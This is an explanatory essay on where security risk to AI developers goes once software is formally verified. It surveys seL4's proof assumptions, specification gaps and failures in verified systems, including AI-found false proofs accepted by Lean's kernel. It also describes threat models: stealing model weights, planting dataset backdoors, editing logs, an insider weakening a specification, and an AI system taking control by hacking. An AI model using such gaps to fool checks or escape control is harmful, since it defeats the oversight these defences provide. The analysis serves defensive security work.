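# Where AI security risk moves once software is formally verified

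## What is verified, what is protected and what may move

Formal verification uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification for every input the proof covers. The specification states precisely what the program must and must not do. Testing gives weaker assurance because engineers can run a program on only some of its possible inputs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Shellshock, a security hole that went undiscovered for 25 years in Bash, a standard command program on Unix computers.

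Formal verification remained niche for decades because proving a program correct took far more human labour than writing it. The labour required is now falling. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. If this continues, an AI developer could have proofs for much of the software in its AI infrastructure (the software, hardware and facilities it uses to train, store and run AI models). Attackers who now get in through programming mistakes would have to find another way in or give up. The remaining danger would depend on which they do and how well their other methods work.

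### A sorting function that passes its proof

A sorting function should return the numbers it receives in ascending order. An engineer specifies that, for any two positions in the output, the number at the earlier position is no greater than the number at the later one. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification for every input, because an empty list has no two positions to compare. The proof checker accepts the program, so it counts as formally verified even though it is useless.

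The engineer forgot to require that the output keep the elements. A first repair might add that every number in the input must appear in the output, and vice versa. For the input 3, 1, 3, this rules out the empty list but still allows 1, 3, which is missing one of the 3s. The Quicksort *Case Study* in the tutorial for F*, a programming language built for such proofs, deliberately starts from a specification with this weakness and leaves the repair as an exercise. The full repair requires every number to occur exactly as often in the output as in the input. Together with ascending order, this leaves only one correct output for each input.

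Bursuc and colleagues found mistakes like these in practice. They gave language models thousands of specifications and asked for programs with proofs. They also read a random sample of the translated specifications by hand, and a handful could be satisfied by a trivial program. In some, a model had lost part of the meaning while translating from another proof language. In others, the people who wrote them had left out part of what their own plain-language description called for.

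An attacker can exploit the gap between what the owner wanted and what the specification requires without invalidating the proof.

### What an attacker wants, and what stands in the way

The most obvious target at an AI developer is the model weights, the numbers learned in training. RAND, an American policy research organisation, explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) why they are worth stealing. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and needs only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights. The stolen copy also runs without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, which helps the defender by making unauthorised copying easier to notice.

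Algorithmic know-how, the techniques that make one developer's models better than another's, has no such bulk. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) locates it in source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads. Some of it can be passed on in a brief conversation or picked up by looking at someone's screen. The paper concludes that cyber controls alone are insufficient, and proofs about software seem unlikely to change that for what people remember.

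An attacker may also want to damage or alter a model without stealing it. *Existential cybersecurity risks and AI*, a research agenda, gives hypothetical cases. In one, an intruder on a dataset server plants examples that create a backdoor, a secret harmful behaviour that only the intruder's inputs trigger. In another, an intruder edits log databases to hide errors in models already in service. Other attackers only want to use the model for a purpose the developer forbids, and they can open an account like any customer. RAND's 2024 analysis excluded both sabotage and the misuse of legitimate access, so its security levels do not measure AI security in general.

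Several layers lie between an attacker and these prizes. A customer's request first reaches an application, the program that feeds text to the model and sends back the answer. The application runs on an operating system, which shares a machine's memory, files and devices among programs. Below the operating system is often a hypervisor, which divides one physical machine into several isolated virtual ones. Firmware, the low-level code that comes with the hardware, starts the machine and controls its components. All of this runs on chips inside a building. Staff look after the equipment, and suppliers delivered nearly every part of the system.

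The application, operating system, hypervisor and firmware are software, so in principle engineers can prove things about all of them. They can also prove things about a chip's design, and RAND includes formal verification of key hardware components among the measures for its highest security level. A proof about the design does not establish that the delivered chip matches it. Nobody can write such a proof about a building, an employee or a supplier. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a proved guarantee to hold but is not itself proved. It usually includes the processor, the boot code and the proof checker.

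Attackers can start at different layers. Someone with a stolen password starts at the application, while someone with physical access to the hardware can start at the chips. An insider, a person who misuses legitimate access willingly or under pressure, may already have access to the weights. *Security*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, mentions that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expected developers to move them back into data centres. An attacker needs only one badly guarded copy. RAND sorts 38 ways of stealing weights into nine categories and warns that extra investment against one category does not make up for gaps in another.

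### RAND's five security levels

RAND grades a system by the attackers it can probably stop. Security Level 1 stops amateurs. Level 2 stops most professionals who attack opportunistically and with moderate effort, and Level 3 stops crime syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should withstand most of the standard operations that the leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies can mount more than a hundred times a year. Level 5, or SL5, is meant to stop the handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, tries to specify what a data centre would need to achieve it.

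From Level 4 of its security levels upward, RAND trusts no software assurance, including formal proofs, at the most critical points and calls for hardware to enforce the protection there. It also calls for two independent security layers at Level 3, four at Level 4 and eight at Level 5. Part of this distrust may be out of date, since RAND was writing before AI systems could produce proofs in bulk. But independent layers also protect against bad hardware and disloyal people, and making proofs easier to produce does little about either.

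The specialists RAND interviewed disagreed about whether any system can withstand the most capable attackers, and the value of proofs depends heavily on the answer. Some thought the Level 3 measures would hold against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever be a serious obstacle to a top-priority operation by a leading state.

### Where the question came from

In June 2022 James Koppel, a computer scientist who works on programming tools, asked on an online forum how much the risk from AI would fall if vulnerabilities in important software dropped to nearly zero. Koppel had in mind a powerful AI system that gains control by hacking into other computers, rather than the thieves and saboteurs described above. The reasoning also applies fairly well to human attackers, though an AI system may be faster and may have fewer ways to act in the physical world.

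Koppel started from the premise that vulnerabilities are mistakes people introduce, so programmers can avoid them. A few verified systems already existed, among them seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core that controls what every other program may access). Koppel then asked readers to assume that the old software still in use, including the code in embedded devices, had also become secure, and that hardware attacks were no longer possible. Setting aside how hard this would be to achieve, Koppel asked what risks would remain.

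Several people answered that attackers would go around whatever had been proved. One of them, who had about 25 years of hands-on security work, expected attackers to get in through old systems and bad configuration. A password left in an unprotected file, or a rule that grants a program more power than it needs, lets an intruder in without any programming mistake. In this person's experience, a skilled team that an organisation hires to break into its own systems nearly always succeeds if it has enough time. Better defences make attacks harder, which usually leads the attacker to pick another victim.

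The reply about old systems does not fully answer Koppel's question, which assumed that problem was solved. It is still useful as a forecast, because real developers will not verify everything at once. Configuration is a stronger objection, because an administrator can give the wrong person access to a program that meets its specification perfectly. Other replies pointed to manipulation of people, which would also remain possible under Koppel's assumptions.

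Others were less pessimistic. One person imagined an AI system that outdoes humans at any task involving text or code but lags in robotics. Secure software would block its strongest line of attack and leave it with physical methods, which require slow experiments and real equipment. Another argued that better security mostly gives people more time, for instance by stopping a theft while a leading developer pauses to work on safety, and that this time can matter a lot. The same person also thought people were too quick to give up on the human side of security, since some military laboratories already work cut off from outside networks and search staff for USB sticks on the way out.

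The reply about money has aged worst. According to it, software failures cost tens of billions of dollars a year, while building all software to verified standards would cost trillions. This rough estimate was made in 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT, and assumed that people would write the proofs.

### Does the risk move or disappear?

The replies were arguing about what criminologists call displacement, in which a blocked attack reappears in another place, at another time, against another target or by another method. If a group can no longer exploit a bug in a developer's server and bribes one of the developer's engineers to reach the same goal, that is tactical displacement. If the group attacks a competitor with unverified software instead, it has changed its target.

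The opposite of displacement is diffusion of benefits, in which a defence also reduces attacks it was not aimed at. For example, formally verified access-control code keeps out strangers, and it also stops an employee who would have needed a software flaw to reach files beyond their permissions. RAND describes the reverse case, where measures against insiders also hinder outsiders who pose as insiders. Residual risk is the risk of theft, sabotage or misuse that remains after a defence is in place, counting both displacement and diffusion.

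A small formula shows what people are disagreeing about. Set the expected harm from all attacks on a developer, before verification, at 1. Let *s* be the share of that harm that comes through software flaws the proofs would close. Let *d* be the fraction of the blocked attacks that attackers try again in some other way, and *r* the harm a redirected attack does on average, compared with the original. Let *b* be the fraction by which verification also reduces all the other attacks. Then

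residual risk = (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*) + *s* × *d* × *r*

One expectation is that the risk merely moves because nearly every blocked attacker tries something else and does about as well. In that case *d* and *r* are close to 1, *b* is close to 0, and the residual risk stays close to 1. The opposing expectation, that most of the risk disappears, requires a large *s* and attackers who often give up or do much worse with the options left to them. With invented values of 0.7 for *s*, 0.5 for *d*, 0.4 for *r* and 0.1 for *b*, the residual risk is 0.41. The residual risk could also stay high without any displacement. If only a fifth of the harm came through software flaws in the first place, it could not fall below 0.8 without some diffusion of benefits.

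Where the risk moves probably depends on the attacker. A criminal who wants money can choose among many victims and may leave a well-defended developer alone. A state that wants a particular developer's weights can't switch to another target, but it has the money and time to bribe an engineer or tamper with a shipment of chips.

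## What a proof about software covers and where it stops

A security proof is a conditional statement: if certain conditions hold, the system is secure in a certain sense. The proof checker confirms that the conclusion follows from the conditions. It can't confirm that the conditions are true of the machine in the data centre. Five of them matter to an attacker:

- The specification captures the policy the owner intended.
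- The mathematical model in the proof matches the real machine.
- The components that nobody proved correct work correctly anyway.
- The owner runs the configuration that the proof covers.
- The checker accepts only valid proofs.

Suppose a server runs two programs, one that holds model weights and one that handles network traffic. An attacker has taken over the network program, and a verified kernel should stop it from reading the weights. If the specification is wrong, the attacker can make a request that the owner never meant to allow, and the kernel will grant it as specified. If the proof's model of the hardware leaves out some real effect, the attacker may be able to read the weights through that effect. A flaw in unproved code, such as the code that starts the machine, could give the attacker control of the kernel. If the configuration is wrong, the network program may have permission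 to read the weights. And if the checker accepts a false proof, the kernel could contain an ordinary bug that people no longer look for.

If a condition of the proof is false, the proof is no longer a reason to expect an attack to fail. The attacker still has to find a real weakness to get in.

A security proof covers only attackers whose powers someone has specified, and it applies to a model of the system. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, distinguish withstanding such attackers from withstanding every possible attack, which the phrase "proved secure" can suggest. One of their examples is Rowhammer, an attack in which a program accesses some memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change value. The model assumes that a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. The theorem is still true under that assumption, even if a Rowhammer attack compromises the real system.

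### From security properties down to machine code

The seL4 kernel is a good example because its developers publish the proofs together with a list of the assumptions behind them. seL4 is a microkernel, so it contains only the functions that need full control of the hardware. Everything else, including device drivers and file systems, runs as ordinary programs that the kernel keeps apart. The kernel has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, according to Heiser's *seL4* (2026), while mainstream operating systems have tens of millions. Its small size made the proof possible, because verification effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's size. Even so, the first proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C.

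The proofs form a chain. At the top are security properties, such as "no program changes data without permission". Below them is the abstract specification, which describes what the kernel does in response to every request. Then comes the C code, and at the bottom is the binary, the machine code that the processor runs. If each name stands for the set of behaviours possible at that level, the chain is

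binary ⊆ C code ⊆ abstract specification

Functional correctness links the C code to the specification, meaning that the code behaves only as the specification describes. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, this also rules out whole classes of common programming errors, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it.

Without the link to the binary, the owner would have to trust the compiler, the program that turns C into machine code. Heiser expects the compiler that seL4 uses to have bugs because it has hundreds of thousands of lines of code. It might also interpret ambiguous parts of C differently from the proof. Separate tools therefore prove that the machine code of a particular compiled kernel does what the C code does.

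The security properties at the top concern the programs that run on the kernel:

- Integrity means that a program cannot modify data without authorisation.
- Availability means that it cannot interfere with another program's access to resources.
- Confidentiality means that it cannot learn another program's information without authorisation.

Non-interference is the precise form of confidentiality. If two states of the machine look identical to program B, and every program permitted to send information to B is in the same condition in both, then the states must still look identical to B after the kernel takes one step from each. Nothing B observes can then depend on a secret elsewhere in the machine. An older list of caveats for seL4 calls the property "intransitive" non-interference because permissions do not chain. Program A may send data to a firewall, and the firewall may send data to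 B, without A having permission to send data directly to B.

An integrity proof about the specification extends easily to the binary. If the specification allows no unauthorised writes, neither does the binary, because the binary's behaviours are a subset of the specification's. Confidentiality needs a more careful argument because it compares pairs of runs, but the seL4 developers have connected their confidentiality proof to the code as well.

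On the imaginary server, integrity stops the network program from overwriting the weights. Confidentiality stops it from obtaining them except through channels the owner has set up. But the model's answers have to reach the network program, so the owner must set up a channel to it from the program that holds the weights. The kernel does not check what passes through that channel, so every seL4 theorem still holds even if a flaw in the program with the weights makes it send them out as an answer.

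### What the seL4 proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the parts of the trusted computing base, some of which are code. On Arm processors, the proof assumes that about 340 lines of assembly code, which handle entry to and exit from the kernel, are correct. The proof also starts after the kernel has loaded and reached a consistent initial state, which leaves out about 1,200 lines of boot code. An attacker who controls the start-up could put the kernel into a state that the proof doesn't cover.

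The hardware must behave as the model predicts, be free of tampering, and run within its operating conditions. The assembly code must also correctly manage the processor's caches and its stored address translations, which record where each program's data sits in physical memory. If the code fails to remove an outdated translation, a program could keep access to memory that now belongs to another program.

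Virtual memory gives each program its own view of memory, and the developers verified how the kernel uses it to separate programs. But virtual memory also affects how the kernel reaches its own memory. For that, the developers had to work out by hand which conditions the kernel must meet, and the checker would not detect a condition they forgot.

The assumption about direct memory access (DMA) matters most for AI infrastructure. Many devices can read and write memory without going through the processor, so the kernel's usual protections do not apply to them. The proof assumes that such devices are absent or do not misbehave, for instance by overwriting the kernel. AI servers contain many such devices, including accelerators and network cards, which constantly move data this way. For the proof to carry over, the seL4 Foundation requires the owner to verify the drivers for these devices too.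 Some hardware can restrict each device to certain memory, but the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists no configuration whose proofs take it into account.

The confidentiality proof assumes that the model includes every channel through which information can travel. The developers know this is false because the model leaves out timing, so the conclusion holds only for the channels in the model.

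The last assumption is that the proof checker is correct. The proofs down to the C code use Isabelle/HOL, which has only a small core that users must trust, and a separate small tool can recheck its proofs. Some of the tools for the step from C to binary offer less assurance. The seL4 Foundation considers an error in proof checking very unlikely and advises people to worry about the other assumptions first. That advice seems right for a kernel with a few long-studied proofs, but it would need a qualification for AI-written proofs.

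### Which machines have which proofs

Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that downloading seL4 does not give someone a verified kernel, because the proofs apply only to particular processors and settings. The list of verified configurations is partly out of date. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that the security proofs for 64-bit Arm are now complete, and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* reports that the proofs for 64-bit RISC-V, an open processor design, extend to the binary.

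| Platform | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality | Link to the binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (Sabre Lite board) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm as a hypervisor | Yes | No | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes, except an optimised shortcut for common requests | No | No |

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) reports a functional correctness proof on 64-bit RISC-V for a version of seL4 that also controls how much processor time each program gets. The same proof for 64-bit Arm was still under way in July 2026.

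All these proofs are for a single processor core. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* gives late 2028 as the date for proofs of a design that runs a separate kernel on each core. AI servers have many cores, and a large share of these servers use x86 processors, for which seL4 has no security proofs and no verified hypervisor mode. A developer who installed seL4 on such a machine today would get a carefully written kernel without most of the guarantee.

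Even on a fully verified platform, security depends on how the system is configured. The integrity theorem holds only if the owner has not given isolated programs write access to each other. Confidentiality holds between groups of programs that the kernel schedules separately, but not necessarily between programs in the same group. For some configurations, seL4 has a verified tool that reads a description of what each program may access and sets up the machine to match, but someone still has to write the description correctly.

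### Fine print and side effects

Murray, who helped prove seL4's confidentiality, and van Oorschot compare a proof's assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy. Few people read these assumptions. In February 2018 Google listed over 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project's own site explained why the proofs don't guarantee this. Even Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to teach it.

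Some assumptions are buried in the model, where even experts may miss them. Murray and van Oorschot describe a roughly 7,000-line model of an Arm processor. Arm's manual leaves certain results "unknown", meaning they can differ each time. The model represents them all by one fixed constant, so it would almost certainly let someone prove that an instruction always returns the same unknown value, which is false of real chips. Murray and van Oorschot doubt that this harms the security proofs that use the model, but a different theorem about the same model could be worthless.

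They also argue that proofs have side effects on the system. To make a proof possible, engineers change the code or restrict how people may use it. For example, seL4's confidentiality proof requires the owner to turn off device interrupts, so drivers must repeatedly check their devices for new events. An owner who cares only about separating memory might want to leave interrupts on, but then the theorem no longer applies, and in 2018 nobody had proved a version that allows them.

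Murray and van Oorschot describe two sets of measures, the changes and restrictions that a proof needs and those that would stop real attacks. Measures in both sets are worth having. Those only in the first reduce performance or functionality without improving security, and those only in the second are defences that the proof gives nobody a reason to add. Some changes made for a proof may even do harm. The seL4 developers introduced a new scheduler to prove that programs could not signal to each other through stored data, but it might have opened certain timing channels. Murray and van Oorschot present the two sets as thought experiments and do not measure them, so their argument shows that a proof can miss most real attacks, but not how often this happens.

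Their other complaint is that proofs are brittle. Changing one line of code can invalidate a large amount of reasoning, and when one assumption fails, nobody knows how to measure how much of the guarantee is left. They expect some of it usually survives. The seL4 list supports this, since the assumption about information channels applies only to confidentiality. A timing leak may reveal a secret, but the integrity theorem still holds. However, a device that overwrites the kernel voids every guarantee.

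The seL4 developers see the list of assumptions as an advantage because it lets reviewers concentrate on a few small, specific pieces instead of searching thousands of lines of C for mistakes. Gerwin Klein, who led the original proof, wrote in a 2009 passage quoted by Murray and van Oorschot that anyone who wants to attack the proved properties would have to look at the assumptions. For version 17.0.0, the developers audited the code that the proofs leave out and fixed a number of issues there, some of which Anthropic had reported.

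This is a good answer for the code, since an unverified kernel depends on the same hardware, boot code and devices, and also on thousands of lines of C that may be wrong. It is weaker for hardware, because the single assumption that "the hardware works correctly" covers an entire processor that the owner usually can't inspect. Attackers can also read the list of assumptions. It helps the defender only if someone checks that each one holds in the actual building, and Murray and van Oorschot observe that few people outside certification laboratories have any incentive to do so.

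### Cheap proofs make the specification the bottleneck

When an AI system writes a proof, a checker can verify it, so nobody has to trust the AI system. But no checker can verify that the specification matches what the owner wants, because that exists only as an informal idea. In discussing seL4, Heiser points out that nobody can formally prove that a specification has all the properties people expect of it. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining work and mistakes will be in deciding what to prove.

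The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) gives the example of a service specified to take a line of input, interpret it and execute it. Engineers could prove that the service does exactly this, and any stranger could still run commands on the machine. Even a simple queue that several programs share involves less obvious choices. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, ask whether items must leave in the order they arrived, which operations happen in a single step, and whether the machine can run out of memory. Someone has to answer these questions before anyone can prove that the queue is correct.

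AI systems can also write the specification, but two things can then go wrong. First, the formal model may not match the program. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude to model how Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines, gets those copies to agree. Claude essentially reproduced the textbook version of the method from the original research paper. The model passed every check but had little in common with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such specifications scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the code.

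The other danger is that the theorem proved is not the one anyone wanted. In another test, researchers gave AI systems a deliberately false statement: if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. One system translated the statement into formal language but declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false statement became provable. A theorem that a server never releases weights in response to a request that is both signed and unsigned would be just as easy to prove, but useless because no such request can exist.

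In another study Tolmach and Klaus cite, proof software accepted 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements of graduate-level mathematics, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. Using a second model as a reviewer helps only partly. In a study of program specifications, AI reviewers missed a quarter of the failures. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification, so they have a commercial reason to stress how hard specifications are. But the figures come from other groups, and Bursuc and colleagues found the same kinds of mistakes in their own collection. Models are improving quickly, so the success rates will probably rise.

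An outside attacker can read a published specification and look for attacks it doesn't forbid. An insider who can edit the specification can weaken one line and have an AI system produce a new proof. When people wrote proofs by hand, such a change might have broken months of work and attracted attention. If an AI system can redo the proof with little effort, the change may go unnoticed, so the specification needs at least as much protection as the code.

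There are partial remedies. The seL4 developers proved security properties of the specification, which catches some omissions, and they still test verified code to see whether it does what they meant. Tolmach and Klaus recommend using fixed rules, rather than an AI system's interpretation, to translate programs into models. Where that is impractical, engineers can run the model and the program on the same inputs and compare the results. Even with these measures, someone who understands the policy has to read the specification. If each specification took an expert as long as seL4's took Pierce, a hundred components would take about two years. Most will be simpler, but an AI developer may have thousands of components.

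Each condition of a proof leaves its own kind of attack open when it fails:

| Condition | How it can fail | Attack it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The specification captures the intended policy | Someone omits a requirement, includes an impossible premise or weakens a line | Requests that the system permits but the owner never wanted; sabotage of the specification by an insider |
| The model matches the machine | The model leaves out timing or memory faults | Side channels; faults that the attacker causes in the hardware |
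| The unproved components work correctly | Boot code, firmware or a device with direct memory access misbehaves | Tampering with hardware or start-up code, including by a supplier |
| The owner runs the proved configuration | An administrator turns on an unproved feature or grants too much access | Ordinary software bugs in that feature; stolen passwords; deception of the administrator |
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | The checker has a bug, or someone replaces it | A false proof that hides a bug or a backdoor |

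## What has failed in verified systems

A security proof depends on five conditions, and four of them have failed in systems that researchers tested and wrote about. Specifications left something out, a model did not match the machine, unproved components had bugs, and proof checkers accepted false proofs. The researchers reported no failures of the fifth condition, correct configuration, perhaps only because they usually set up the software themselves.

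The proved code itself has held up very well. Any forecast of where attackers will go depends partly on whether that is because proofs work or because testers were looking elsewhere.

### lean-zip and 105 million test runs

zlib is a data-compression library that a great many programs rely on. Ten AI agents working autonomously wrote a version of it, lean-zip, in Lean, a language in which people can both write programs and prove things about them. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Claude then tried to break it in April 2026.

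One of lean-zip's main theorems concerns a round trip. For any data of less than one gigabyte, and any compression level,

decompress(compress(*data*, *level*)) = *data*

lean-zip's round-trip theorem guarantees that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original data. Taken alone, the theorem would also hold for a compressor that changes nothing, just as a function that always returns an empty list can satisfy a careless specification of sorting. lean-zip has further proofs about the parts of the standard compression format. The round-trip theorem also applies only to data that lean-zip compressed, whereas an attacker would send a file that no legitimate compressor produces. In June 2026 the developers of Lean showed a later version of the theorem, in which the caller chooses the size limit.

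The tester first removed all theorems, specifications and documentation, in case Claude gave up early on code it believed to be free of bugs. The tester also removed links to the original C version of zlib. Claude then spent about 19 hours fuzzing the remaining code, running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Sixteen fuzzers worked in parallel on six entry points to the library, such as unpacking a ZIP archive or compressing a file. Claude also wrote 48 malicious files modelled on known flaws in zlib and used tools that detect memory faults. There were 105,823,818 runs in total.

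Claude found no memory faults in the compiled Lean code, but it found two bugs. One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses for basic jobs such as reserving memory. When a program requests an extremely large amount of memory, the runtime adds a little for bookkeeping, and the sum wraps round to a small number. The program then writes into a buffer far too short for its data. Every version of Lean 4 up to that point had this flaw. The runtime is part of the trusted computing base, so the theorems about lean-zip assume that it works.

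The other bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files. Nobody had proved any theorems about this parser. It took whatever size the header gave and tried to reserve that much memory, so a tiny file could crash the program. The standard unzip tool first compares the header with the actual size of the file.

The clean result for the proved code is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence for the proofs than it looks. The tools mostly looked for crashes and memory faults, while the round-trip theorem rules out wrong output. Lean prevents most memory faults even without proofs, and the Lean code of the unproved parser had none either. Claude, which had no information about the proofs, attributed the clean result to Lean's type system.

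### A compiler and three distributed systems

An older study is a better test of proofs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other C compilers. CompCert's developers had proved that most of its translation steps preserve a program's meaning. The team's tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If one compiler's result differed from the majority, that compiler was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs across the compilers they tested.

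Six bugs in CompCert's front end, which interprets the C text before the proved part takes over, silently produced wrong programs. One of them made the compiler mishandle a comparison with a negative number. Two more bugs came from an incomplete model of the PowerPC processor. The developers had not limited a number that must fit into 16 bits, because they expected the assembler, a later tool, to reject anything too large. It did, so these two bugs did not lead to wrong programs.

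But Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, where a compiler rearranges code to make it faster. They had designed Csmith mainly to find bugs there, and it found them in every other compiler they tested. They tested CompCert for about six years of processor time. CompCert attempts fewer optimisations than the big compilers, which could explain part of the difference. However, GCC and LLVM, the two main open-source compilers, had 23 bugs that appeared even with optimisation switched off. CompCert's main developer responded to the study by extending the proofs to some of the front end.

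Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each of them keeps copies of data on several machines and has proofs about how the copies stay consistent. Code review and testing turned up 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. (One sentence in the paper mentions four tool bugs, but the paper lists only three, and only three fit the total.)

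Five of the eleven shim bugs involved communication, three involved writing to disk and three involved resource limits. Nine made a server crash or hang. The bug most like a classic security hole was in Verdi, which separated commands by spaces and line breaks but did not check for these characters inside the data a client sent, so a client could insert extra commands. The proof assumed that commands reached the verified code as the client had intended them.

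A proof covers only what the specification requires, as a bug in IronFleet's specification shows. A client may send IronFleet the same request twice, for instance because it thinks the network lost the first copy. IronFleet's code executed such a request only once, but its specification did not require this. When the researchers changed seven lines to disable this protection, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because they interpreted the property they had proved differently from the researchers. Even so, an application built on IronFleet could have gone wrong.

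The bugs in the verification tools were more alarming. When the proving program crashed, IronFleet's build tool misread the output and reported that verification had succeeded, so it would accept any program. The copy of the proving program shipped with IronFleet did crash on start-up, because its developers had packaged the wrong libraries with it. The part of the tools that does the logical reasoning was not at fault.

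Fonseca and colleagues also spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the consistency protocols, which are notoriously hard to implement, and found none. Four mature systems without proofs had 12 confirmed protocol bugs between them in one year of reports. The researchers warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems have far more features and users.

### The Wi-Fi handshake

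KRACK, an attack on Wi-Fi published in 2017, shows that a protocol can be insecure even when a proof about it is correct. When a device joins a protected network, the two exchange four messages to agree on a fresh encryption key. Researchers had proved in 2005 that this key stays secret and that each side can confirm the other's identity. Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens then showed, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, that a nearby attacker could make a device install the same key twice. Reinstalling the key resets a counter whose values must never repeat while the key is in use, and the repeated values let the attacker decrypt some of the traffic.

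The attack did not violate either proved property, because the attacker never learned the key or impersonated the other side. The proof did not cover when a device installs the key, and the Wi-Fi standard let a device install the same key again. Windows and iOS were not vulnerable to the main version of the attack because they departed from the standard.

The proof covered the protocol, not any program. But a machine-checked proof that a program follows the standard would not have helped, because the flaw was in the standard. AI systems that prove code against existing standards will carry over such mistakes.

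### How Lean accepted false proofs

In the summer of 2026, researchers used AI systems to look for false proofs that Lean would accept, and they found several. The seL4 Foundation advises worrying about the proof checker last, but that advice suits proofs that people wrote in good faith.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers. Lean accepted it without any gaps or extra assumptions. The fault was in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every proof. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explained the fault in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

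Lean gives every expression a type, such as "whole number" or "list of words", and the kernel must reject expressions whose parts have mismatched types. For certain complicated definitions, the kernel first builds a simpler auxiliary version and checks that. If the definition had a parameter that its contents never used, the auxiliary version left it out, so the kernel never checked the expression given for it. An expression of the wrong type could therefore go undetected. This led to a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved.

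Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the bad expression, but the false proof bypassed it with a program that runs inside Lean and passes the definition straight to the kernel. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short example and reported it, and the Lean team had a fix within an hour. De Moura calls the flaw a mistake in Lean's implementation, not in its underlying theory.

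The disproof had also passed nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. nanoda checked the place that Lean's kernel skipped, but a week-old version had an unrelated bug that let the bad expression through. Someone had already reported that bug, and the current version would have rejected the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report.

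Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, compares the flaw to a software supply chain compromise. Someone could publish a useful-looking Lean library that contains a hidden program, and a developer who builds a project with it might get a worthless safety proof. The victim has to build or check the malicious project, which limits the danger. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* (2026), an entry in a public list of vulnerabilities, rates the flaw 6.8 out of 10.

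According to Brossard, De Moura expected more such cases, commenting that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". Six days before this fix, Lean (2026) had released another for a kernel flaw that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. In August, according to Lean's release notes for version 4.33.1 (2026), the team blocked three more ways to produce a false proof. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found them with the company's internal models.

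Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another flaw, which the security firm found while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. Lean has a function that extracts part of a text. When the requested position was extremely large, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. A proof could use both results to derive a contradiction. The flaw was outside Lean's kernel, and Lean lists the compiler as an extra assumption of any such proof, so a careful reader could have spotted it.

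| Release with the fix, 2026 | What was wrong | Did other checks help? |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | The kernel accepted definitions containing an undefined variable | Yes, Lean's recommended procedure for untrusted proofs was not affected |
| 28 July | The kernel skipped an unused parameter | Current nanoda rejects the false proof; a week-old version accepted it |
| 21 August | The kernel's answer to whether two expressions are equal depended on earlier questions | Yes, nanoda rejects both known false proofs |
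| 21 August | The kernel misjudged whether an expression was a proposition | No, nanoda accepted the false proof too |
| 21 August | A counter in the runtime overflowed and corrupted memory | Yes, kernels that do not use Lean's runtime were not affected |
| 14 September | A compiled text function did not match its logical definition | The list of assumptions revealed it |

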